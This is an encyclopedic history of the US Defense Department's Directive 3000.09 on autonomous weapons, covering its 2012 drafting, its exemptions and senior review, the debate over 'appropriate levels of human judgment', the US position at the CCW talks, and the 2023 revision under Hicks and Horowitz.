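# The Pentagon officials behind Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

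## Writing and signing the directive, 2012

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic released a report on such weapons. It was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons announced by any country, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a revision in January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another.

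A DoD directive is a standing order that binds the whole department, including the military services, combatant commands and defense agencies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directives Program* (2012), which set the rules for such documents, reserved directives for subjects that need direct oversight by the department's most senior leaders. Only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary could sign one, apart from some organizational charters. A directive was supposed to set policy and assign responsibilities in eight pages or fewer and leave procedure to lower-ranking documents. Directive 3000.09 was fifteen pages long, and its enclosures contained a review procedure and testing rules.

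Scharre, who drafted the directive, recalled in Sauer and Scharre's *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of force?* (2021) that militaries had used automated defenses since the 1980s, some with a mode in which the machine fires and a person only supervises. In the summer of 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The Federation of American Scientists cited that recommendation alongside the new directive in a notice the week after Carter signed it. It is unclear whether the board's report prompted the directive. Carter, the former Deputy Secretary, later gave a different reason. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a *Daedalus* essay, he remembered picturing a press conference on the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders, and having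 nothing to tell reporters except that the machine did it. He thought the public would rightly find that answer immoral.

### Drafter, sponsor and signatory

Paul Scharre led the working group that wrote the text. Scharre had been an Army Ranger in Afghanistan and was by then a civilian policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Just Security's *Paul Scharre*, a contributor's profile, dates Scharre's work there to 2008–2013 and also credits Scharre with a leading part in the department's first policy on directed-energy weapons. The profile dates Scharre's time as special assistant to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy to 2013, after the directive was written.

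The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy sponsored the directive, and the abbreviation USD(P) appears at the top of its first page. A sponsoring office drafts a directive, guides it through the Pentagon's review and maintains it once it is in force. Under the rulebook, the Pentagon's lawyers first checked a draft for legal objections. Other parts of the department then sent formal comments, and the lawyers reviewed the resulting draft twice more before it went for signature. The process could take up to 127 working days. This edition of the rulebook came out only eight weeks before Carter signed the directive, so the early stages may have followed the previous edition.

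Little else is on record. Scharre says in *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, that he led the group, but he names no other drafters and no superiors in the introduction or the chapter on the directive. The only name on the directive is Carter's. These sources don't establish when the group began, which offices objected to what, or who proposed the phrase about human judgment that became the directive's best-known line.

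In his essay, Carter wrote of "conceiving of this directive" and of having established the policy, but did not mention a working group. The two accounts are compatible, since a Deputy Secretary can want a policy and leave staff to write it. However, Carter was recalling events from ten years earlier, and some details are imprecise. He called the document a memorandum, which under the department's rules is a separate type of document that lasts six months. He also wrote that the department had reissued and refined the guidance several times, but by then it had made only one amendment, which it described as administrative.

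The directive does not require a "man in the loop". Carter explained that this was deliberate, because such a rule would have been "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible". A guided anti-air missile, for example, already steers itself for at least the last part of its flight, using a seeker in its nose and software written years earlier, so nobody can be in the loop during that time. Carter said the drafters chose language that pointed toward more practical forms of human judgment, built into the weapon and the way people use it. The main dispute over the directive became what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means in a given case.

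### Which weapons needed no extra approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) sorted weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. Selecting meant deciding that a particular target or group of targets would be attacked. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select targets and attack them on its own after someone has activated it, and semi-autonomous if its designers meant it to attack only targets that an operator has already selected. It did not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for instance with a laser or a wire.

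Semi-autonomous weapons made up the largest exempt class. Such a weapon may find and track possible targets, rank the ones its operator has chosen, time the shot and home in, provided that a person has decided what to hit. Britain's Brimstone missile, which the directive never governed, is close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous. A pilot can fire several Brimstones at a cluster of vehicles inside a set area, and the missiles divide the targets among themselves. Scharre classes the Brimstone as semi-autonomous because it cannot loiter, so the pilot has to know beforehand that the vehicles are there. A drone with the same seeker and software that could patrol the area and wait for targets would be an autonomous weapon.

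The definition counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that make it likely the seeker will see only the targets they chose. This is a weakness, because a missile's class then depends partly on how crews use it, which inspecting the hardware can't determine. The drafters were stricter about weapons on unmanned platforms, requiring that the system not pick new targets by itself if the communications link failed.

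Operator-supervised autonomous weapons ("human-supervised" in the 2012 wording) were exempt only when they defended a manned base, vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and they could not select human beings as targets. Scharre's example is the Aegis system, which defends warships against incoming missiles and aircraft while an operator watches and can stop it. Taken literally, the words "manned" and "local defense" excluded the same gun or missile if it protected an unmanned ship or went looking for the attacker.

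The remaining exemption went to autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a system that jams enemy radars.

All three kinds were already in wide use. Scharre described them as having a "green light", meaning that a developer who wanted to use autonomy in familiar ways could go through the normal acquisition process without further permission. Anything else got a "yellow light" and went to senior review. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys them without human approval, would have needed that review if an American service had proposed it, because one exemption allowed only non-kinetic attack and another covered only defense.

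### Testing, senior review and the waiver

Exempt weapons still had to meet the directive's rules on design and testing. The aim was to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive's broad definition of failure covers coding errors, operator mistakes, and the effects of enemy jamming, spoofing and decoys.

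Developers had to verify and validate hardware and software, then test the whole system in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary. The weapon had to finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask for more human input. Testers also had to look for unanticipated behavior that emerges only in a complex environment. Any change to the system after the initial operational tests required more testing. Engineers would run regression tests, which check whether a software change has broken something that used to work, and would identify any new operating states. Each new state needed its own tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could send the entire system back for trials.

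How much protection this gave depended on whether good tests existed. Bradford Tousley, who directed the Tactical Technology Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told Scharre that autonomous technology might advance far beyond the ability to test it. The drafters seem to have seen the problem, since they made the under secretary for acquisition responsible for developing new test methods.

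A weapon outside the exemptions needed the approval of three officials: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to approve it before formal development, roughly when large spending begins, based on a design and a set of plans. They had to approve it again before fielding, based on the finished system and its crews and training.

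| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrated that they can exercise it |
| Timing | The system is designed to finish in the intended time, or else stop or seek input | No separate item |
| Safeguards | The design addresses failures and loss of control | Sufficient safeties and anti-tamper devices are in place |
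| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions, including enemy action |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Whether a weapon needed review depended on its intended use, so one that was exempt at first could need review later. Combatant commanders were not to use or modify an approved system in a way that took it outside the exemptions without going back to the same three officials.

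In cases of "urgent military operational need", the three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the requirements of the review, including the testing criteria and even the criterion on human judgment. Only the legal review was still required.

For some years, no weapon went through the review. Frank Kendall, who held the acquisition post under President Obama and so was one of the three approvers, told Scharre that no weapon had been autonomous enough to trigger it: "We haven't had anything that was even remotely close to autonomously lethal." It is unclear from his remark whether the directive had discouraged proposals or nobody had a weapon to propose.

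### Neither a ban nor a ten-year moratorium

Many readers, including some in the military, have mistaken the directive for a ban. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him and says he "is simply wrong."

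The directive's text supports CSIS's reading. A procedure for approving non-exempt weapons makes sense only if officials may approve them. The words about not selecting humans as targets limit only one exemption. A weapon designed to select people would have lost that exemption and gone to the three officials, who could have approved it. Carter's essay is misleading on this point. When Carter was asked as Secretary of Defense, between 2015 and 2017, whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons, he answered no and said the department would not use truly autonomous systems to apply lethal force. That answer described what Carter's Pentagon intended, and it went further than the directive he had signed.

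Other officials at the time were more relaxed. Kendall told Scharre that letting a machine pick out enemy radars seemed fairly straightforward and might be possible "relatively soon". Bob Work, who could grant waivers as Deputy Secretary from 2014 to 2017, was not worried by loitering weapons that choose their own targets, so long as commanders first estimated the likely collateral damage in the area.

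In *US killer robot policy*, a 2013 article for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mark Gubrud reported that some readers took the directive to impose a ten-year pause for debate on ethics and safeguards. That reading probably came from the last paragraph above Carter's signature, which required the department to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years. Otherwise it would expire on 21 November 2022 and come off the department's website.

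That clause was boilerplate. The rulebook required a five-year review for every directive. Certification allowed two more years, after which the sponsor had to reissue or cancel the document. No directive could last more than ten years unless an administrative official granted an extension. The rulebook ended with the same clause, which gave its own expiry date as 26 September 2022. The date in Directive 3000.09 therefore limited how long the policy would last. It did not delay weapons, which the three officials could have approved from the day Carter signed. If the directive had lapsed, the special review would have ended too.

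The directive did not lapse, because the Department of Defense removed its expiry clause first. On 8 May 2017, six months before the five-year deadline, the department published an amended text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) with "Change 1". A new paragraph describes the changes as administrative updates to titles and references. Most of them were. For example, a reference to a 2013 policy on non-lethal weapons replaced one to its 1996 predecessor. The definitions, the exemptions and the review stayed the same. But the paragraph on the effective date now gave only the 2012 date, with no deadline or expiry, and the summary of changes did not mention the deletion.

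The removal of the expiry date was probably housekeeping, although the 2012 rulebook limits administrative changes to nonsubstantive matters such as titles, dates of references and the names of offices, and an expiry date seems more substantive than those. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5025.01* (2014), a later edition of the rulebook that the department amended in October 2014, appears to strike out its own ten-year expiry line, which suggests that the department was dropping such dates generally. No statement from the department confirms this for Directive 3000.09. The 2012 text remained in force past its original expiry date, until the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it on 25 January 2023.

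## "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and its critics after 2012

While the 2012 text was in force, most of the argument about it concerned its requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define the phrase.

The sentence is a rule about design, and it covers both the commander who decides to send a weapon into an area and the operator who watches a screen, since each exercises judgment over the use of force. The directive does not specify what each must judge or when, and it does not require anyone to approve each attack. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense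 Primer* (2026) concludes that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually.

An operator could therefore meet the standard by approving every shot. A commander might also meet it by launching a weapon that picks its own targets in an area the commander has studied. Whether that is "appropriate" depends on the case. The officials who conduct the senior review decide this for weapons outside the exemptions.

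### The official case for flexibility

The United States defended this wording in Geneva, where the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in 2014. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, the US delegation's opening statement in April 2016, Meier (2016) argued that people and machines interact throughout a weapon's development and use, not only when someone decides to engage a target. He therefore preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the rival phrase "meaningful human control", which he considered subjective, though the same objection applies to "appropriate".

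In another 2016 statement, the United States said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the environment, according to Noah Tan's 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Americans said that no "one size fits all" standard would work, according to *CCW Report*, a campaigners' newsletter from Reaching Critical Will.

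The delegation gave a fuller explanation in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which had taken over the talks in 2017. The appropriate level can differ by weapon, by kind of warfare, and even by function within a single weapon. For example, the Phalanx hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be more appropriate.

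The paper's best argument is that judgment is different from control. An operator who reflexively approves whatever a computer recommends may have full control of the weapon but is exercising little judgment. Automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks and giving the operator time to understand the situation. The Americans cited an Air Force system that takes the controls when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns them once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the aircraft does what the pilot wants.

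The delegation acknowledged that the standard reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make some targeting decisions. Such weapons would not have to understand the law, because a commander could confine one to an enemy headquarters complex, where the whole area is a lawful target, or engineers could program it to attack only the kinds of signal that enemy radars emit and civilian objects generally do not.

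These examples show that no single amount of control suits every weapon, but a policy could still set a minimum. The Pentagon could, for instance, have required that a person always set the area and duration of an attack, and left the rest open. Reaching Critical Will similarly complained in 2016 that the Americans had not made clear how much judgment an individual attack requires.

### Too vague, too permissive, or stricter than it was

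*Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, had already called for a worldwide ban. In their April 2013 review of the directive, the two groups welcomed the reference to human judgment but asked what level would be appropriate, and whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons could meet the standard. They accepted that a concrete definition was difficult at that stage, but said the Pentagon would need one if it pursued greater autonomy.

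The 2018 American paper does not answer the question about the dozen weapons. By its reasoning, one operator might be enough for a dozen interceptors during a missile attack but not nearly enough for a dozen armed drones over a town.

Other parts of the review misread the directive. The two organizations described it as effectively a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, treated the senior review as a waiver, and said the directive required a human "in the loop" for lethal force. A Pentagon spokesman later told Mark Gubrud, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything." The organizations correctly noted that the directive didn't cover the CIA, which was then carrying out drone strikes, although no Pentagon directive could have. They also warned that voluntary restraint might not last if other countries fielded such weapons.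 Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive inadequate too.

Human Rights Watch and the United States both want a person to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Their deeper disagreement is over how long before a strike this may happen and how many strikes one decision may cover. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that the weighing requires human judgment case by case, so a person must be in control in each instance. The United States replied in 2018 that the commander makes the legal judgments when using the weapon and remains responsible for them.

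Gubrud thought that people had mistaken a permissive policy for a cautious one. His first reaction, in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Gubrud 2012), written six days after the signing, had been mixed. He approved of classing supervised weapons as autonomous and summed up the policy as letting machines target machines and men target men. By September 2013, in his article for ICRAC, he took the directive's message to be "full speed ahead." By his account, the Pentagon had convened the drafting group in the spring of 2011 amid resistance inside the military. At a meeting in 2003, senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers had doubted that they could ever approve an autonomous weapon. Gubrud believed that the directive overrode such doubts and showed manufacturers that the Pentagon was serious.

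Gubrud was more persuasive about semi-autonomous weapons, which need no senior review as long as an operator selects the targets. The directive does not specify what the operator must do to select a target, and Gubrud asked whether a spoken OK or a gesture would count. If a weapon needs only that, a trivial modification, perhaps a hack, could let it work without an operator. He also argued that homing missiles that find their targets after launch are in practice fully autonomous once in flight.

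The American reply on missiles is that people have already made the decision to attack, either by identifying a target or by programming in a category of target, and the missile only carries it out. But the paper's examples include the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which senses categories of target and guides itself to them. If programming in a category counts as a human decision to attack, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is about as blurred as Gubrud said.

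As of 2022, no Pentagon organization had tried to take an autonomous weapon through the senior review, according to Gregory Allen of CSIS. Allen saw this as proof of how demanding the review was. It would also make sense if developers could get most of what they wanted from semi-autonomous weapons. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. The company's design and operating procedures keep the Altius semi-autonomous, and procedures are easier to change than hardware, although commanders would need approval to change them.

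Some officers believed the rules were stricter than they were. Allen corrected both Colonel Pelini and General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command. Murray had said in April 2021 that he drew the line at lethal force against a person without a human in the decision, and that this was "well within our current policies". The news site Breaking Defense reported his limit as official policy, which it wasn't. Murray's remark is more ambiguous than Pelini's, because a general may set himself a stricter limit than policy does. Pelini's mistake mattered more in practice, because it led him to think policy forbade counter-drone uses of autonomy that the directive exempted from review. Allen proposed a handbook with a diagram showing which weapons needed review.

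### The scattered tank formation

Tan's main example shows how hard it can be to say what an operator has selected. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to destroy it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", and one of the Pentagon's examples is a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan suggests that the word "particular" rules out broad classes such as any armored vehicle, but notes that the Pentagon has not said how narrowly a group must be defined.

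Once the tanks scatter, the answer should depend on how the drones find them. If another drone has followed every tank from the start, the targets are still the ones the commander chose. If the swarm has lost them and searches for anything that looks like a tank, it cannot distinguish the original tanks from others already nearby. It is then choosing targets from a class, as an autonomous weapon does. A boundary around the search area makes mistakes less likely, but it does not mean the commander selected every tank inside it. Tan similarly concludes that the hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order.

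The directive's other rules are more useful here than its definitions. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement in the intended time must stop or request more input, and the 2023 text adds limits on area. The United States told the GGE in 2018 that even an attack on authorized targets could be "unintended" if the facts had changed significantly since the authorization. Its example was a cease-fire, but the same may apply when a formation no longer exists. A swarm that can still reach its operator should therefore request more input. If it has lost contact, the rule for unmanned platforms forbids it to pick targets that the operator had not selected, so it should break off the attack. If a brigade wants its drones to keep searching for targets anyway, it wants an autonomous weapon, which requires senior review.

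Tan also doubts that anyone could hold the commander responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war. The American view is that commanders are responsible for their use of a weapon, however autonomous it is. That view doesn't settle how much of the tanks' behavior the commander should have foreseen.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. The group was not attached to the wording, and in a later briefing it listed "appropriate" human judgment among the terms for the same or a similar idea. ICRAC proposed a stricter test in 2014.

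In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) looked for a definition that fit how armed forces already fight. Scharre had by then moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Michael Horowitz was a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive.

| Standard | What people must know | What people must do | Control after launch |
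|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012) | How the system works and where its limits lie | Exercise "appropriate" judgment, at no fixed moment | The weapon finishes in the intended time, or else stops or asks |
| Article 36 (2013) | Adequate information on the target area, the reason for each suggested target, and the weapon's effects | Start the attack by a positive action, and answer for the outcome | No separate item |
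| ICRAC (2014) | Everything about the target area, including changes since planning | Take an active part, with time to deliberate | A means to suspend or abort quickly |
| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Enough to ensure that the attack is lawful | Make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon | Design, testing and training ensure effective control; no recall needed |

Horowitz and Scharre objected mainly that ICRAC's test excludes weapons people have long accepted, and so does little to explain what is new about autonomy. Commanders have lacked full knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and a stone cannot be called back once it has left the sling. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers for information, but still makes a decision based on it. Someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button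 whenever a light comes on makes no such decision. The US delegation used almost the same example three years later.

Under this definition, the two standards are nearly the same. The third component, which covers design, testing and training, closely resembles the directive, and Horowitz and Scharre list the directive's requirements in support of it. The resemblance is unsurprising, since one of them had led the drafting of the directive. They left open whether a person must control each individual attack, the question that most divided the Pentagon from its critics. Article 36 held that a person must, but allowed that one attack could include several targets.

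Supporters of meaningful human control also disagreed about its legal status. Some saw it as a way to comply with the existing laws of war. Others wanted a new rule that would outlaw any weapon lacking such control, even one that could obey all the existing laws. Horowitz and Scharre identified three concerns people had raised about weapons of that kind: nobody might be accountable for a malfunction, people might cease to feel morally responsible for killing, and a weapon that was lawful when it worked might do enormous damage when it failed. CNAS (2015) told the CCW that it took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

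### American diplomacy at the CCW, 2014 to 2022

At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, most states that spoke, including Britain, France and Germany, stressed meaningful human control, while the United States described its own policy of "appropriate" judgment (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014).

The U.S. delegation tried to focus the talks on how states review new weapons. Its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) proposed a set of best practices, to be ready for the treaty's 2016 review conference. At a meeting in April 2016, Meier asked for a non-binding document on weapons reviews and said that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" future autonomous weapons. He also wanted the discussion to exclude existing defenses such as Patriot and Aegis. At the same meeting, members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) demanded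 human control over every individual attack.

Two years later, Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that virtually all states wanted to keep human control over the use of force. Most used the word "control", and only a few spoke of judgment or intervention. In a working paper that August, the United States argued that control was a useful means but should not be an end in itself. It also opposed codifying best practices for how people and machines work together, because new technology could soon make them obsolete. Instead, it wanted states to share information about their practices and carry out thorough reviews of their own, guided by the basic principles of the law of war.

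In November 2019, the CCW's parties endorsed guiding principles that the GGE had drawn up. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini quote the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, and add that the international consensus ends there. The principle mentions neither control nor judgment, which probably helped both camps accept it. In *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delivered for Human Rights Watch that March, Docherty (2019) had called the principles an inadequate response to the danger.

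The Americans preferred to build on the principles by spelling out what existing law already requires. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement from that September's session, lists possible precautions, including warnings to civilian air traffic, monitoring of the weapon, and torpedoes that sink if they miss. In another statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the Americans said that the discussions had not persuaded them of the need for a new treaty. Their position seems to have changed little by 2024, when the United States was still quoting its 2017 paper to argue that the law should concern how people use a weapon, not how intelligent the machine is. The CCW works by consensus, so American opposition was enough to prevent a treaty there.

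### Scharre after the Pentagon

Scharre has since argued for limits short of a general ban. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) cautioned that a ban based on the failings of today's machines would lose its justification if the machines improved. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Scharre said that AI could spare civilians by making attacks more precise, as guided bombs had done, if armed forces used it for that purpose. He thought autonomous weapons might be acceptable in some parts of the battlefield.

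Scharre is most anxious to keep people in control of escalation. A soldier can follow an ambiguous order to defend himself without starting a war, but Scharre doubts that a machine would understand the consequences in the same way. He is wary of automation in nuclear command for similar reasons. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, dismissed a computer's warning of five incoming American missiles, partly because an attack with only five made no sense to him. An automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

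Scharre's doubts about a ban are largely about competition. If one side's weapons make faster decisions, even bad ones, the other side will feel pressure to take its own people out of the loop. He compares this to high-speed share trading, in which algorithms react to one another within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, but nobody has the power to pause a war. Scharre likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but does not know how countries would impose one. Any agreement would also need the main military powers, and he said in the Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that the important question was where the United States, Russia and China could agree.

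Scharre (2024) argued in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* that governments could adopt practical rules against the worst dangers even if a wholesale ban was unrealistic. He opened with a Ukrainian company's claim to have fielded a fully autonomous drone. In August 2026 he was still discussing on CNN how countries could prevent the worst outcomes, according to CNAS's *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

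Scharre also worries about how automation affects the people who give the orders. He told 80,000 Hours that even if someone still presses the button, that person may be less engaged and feel less responsible for the killing. He wondered whether wars would become more likely or deadlier if nobody lost sleep over them.

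## The January 2023 update under Kathleen Hicks and Michael Horowitz

Michael Horowitz, who led the revision of the directive, came to the Pentagon from the University of Pennsylvania, where he studied how armed forces adopt new technology. His 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, introduced "adoption capacity", a military's ability to put new technologies and tactics into use. Besides his 2015 paper with Scharre on meaningful human control, he had written about the ethics of robotic warfare and about how faster weapons under looser human control might affect deterrence.

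Horowitz's most disputed study was about public opinion on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had invoked the Martens clause against them. The clause, part of the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" on matters that no specific rule covers. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, found in a 2013 survey that most Americans opposed such weapons. Horowitz put a similar question to a convenience sample, which does not represent the whole population. Some respondents got the question without any context. Others read scenarios in which the weapons protected American troops, or in which they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Without context, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support rose when the scenario made the weapons seem more necessary, and Horowitz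 concluded that it was too early to say they violated the public conscience.

In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer. The experiment had no scenario in which the weapons malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had left such scenarios out because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to know whether favorable arguments could sway them. His reply is fair, but the question is narrow, and the experiment shows that opinion can shift without showing where it would settle once people had heard both sides. Horowitz took no position on a ban, and thought any claim that a weapon does or does not violate the public conscience should have to meet a high standard.

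### From first signals to signature

Horowitz started work at the Pentagon in April 2022 as the first director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, according to *Perry World House director takes leave of absence* (Mitovich, 2022). Colin Kahl, then Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, had created the office to bring together policy work on AI, autonomy, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons. The Pentagon later merged it with the office that handles the policy staff's role in the defense budget, and Horowitz ran the combined office as a deputy assistant secretary.

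Six weeks after he arrived, Horowitz told a Washington symposium that it was "an opportune time" to look at the directive again, FedScoop reported in *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The 2017 amendment had deleted the directive's expiry date, but the general ten-year limit on directives still applied, so the decision to revise it was not his.

Horowitz signaled early that the changes would be modest. On 24 May he told Breaking Defense, in an interview for *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon*, that the "fundamental approach" remained sound. In June he named two places to start: the 2012 review procedure relied on an office that no longer existed, and the text predated the department's AI policies. He expected contributions from the military services, the Joint Staff and the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. As with the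 first version, the public record does not show who drafted which clause or what any office objected to.

The department had hoped to finish the update in 2022, but Hicks approved the new text on 25 January 2023, two months after the directive's tenth anniversary. Her statement, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, cited "dramatic advances in technology" and promised leadership in both safety and deploying new systems. The revision added the department's AI ethics principles, which did not exist in 2012. In May 2021, Hicks had issued a memo on carrying out those principles.

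### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman |
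| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons defending manned bases and platforms | Also supervised weapons elsewhere on a network, and those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver | Three officials request it; legal review still required | Any one of four officials may request it; no stated exception for legal review |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
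| AI | No separate rules | AI ethics principles apply |
| Staff support for the review | None specified | Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group |

The department kept the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" word for word. In his clause-by-clause commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) wrote that changing the phrase would have been very significant because it was a centerpiece of the American position at the United Nations. The department also kept the two-stage approval and the basic distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive still excluded cyber weapons. Horowitz said other policies already governed them and the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

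The 2023 update dropped the word "human" from the 2012 definitions' references to a "human operator". Software still cannot count as an operator, because the new glossary defines one as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The drafters also replaced "manned" and "unmanned" throughout.

The update had to change some of the reviewing officials because the department had split the old acquisition post in two in 2018. One successor now joins the review before development and the other before fielding. The update also replaced the Chairman with the Vice Chairman, which the reorganization did not require.

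The update exempted more weapons from senior review. By Scharre's reading, the 2012 text exempted a supervised defensive weapon only if people were near enough to shut it down by hand. The 2023 text also exempts weapons that people supervise remotely over a network. It also lets the Navy put a supervised system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship, to defend that ship, without senior review. Scharre noted that this last exemption lacks the usual restriction to local defense against attacks that are urgent or overwhelming in number, so it is unclear how far from the ship its "defense" may extend. The targets must be equipment, which may have people inside.

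In other respects the review became harder to avoid. A weapon with any autonomous mode no longer qualifies as semi-autonomous, even if crews normally use it in another mode. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Program offices must also record why a weapon is exempt. Scharre compared this to adding a box to check in the acquisition process, where previously nobody had to ask whether a weapon was exempt.

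The drafters dropped the 2012 rule on lost communications for unmanned platforms. Scharre's commentary does not mention the deletion. The new wording probably has much the same effect, because a drone meant to choose targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode and so needs review, unless another exemption applies. The swarm hunting scattered tanks would be such a case. However, the old rule gave engineers a specific requirement for when the link failed, while the new wording depends on how the department intends the weapon to function.

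The 2023 update made the waiver easier to request. It changed "and" to "or" in the waiver clause's list of reviewing officials, so Scharre concluded that in theory any one of them could request a waiver from the Deputy Secretary without the others' agreement. The Department of Defense also removed the exception that had kept the legal review from being waived. The omission may matter little, since a separate paragraph that the waiver clause doesn't cover still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of these weapons.

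### Machinery for the review

The 2012 directive described a review without explaining how to start one. Requests now go to the Under Secretary for Policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, Horowitz's post at the time. The working group advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and what problems it might face. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. Horowitz described its job as putting "the paper package together" for the senior officials, who still make the decision.

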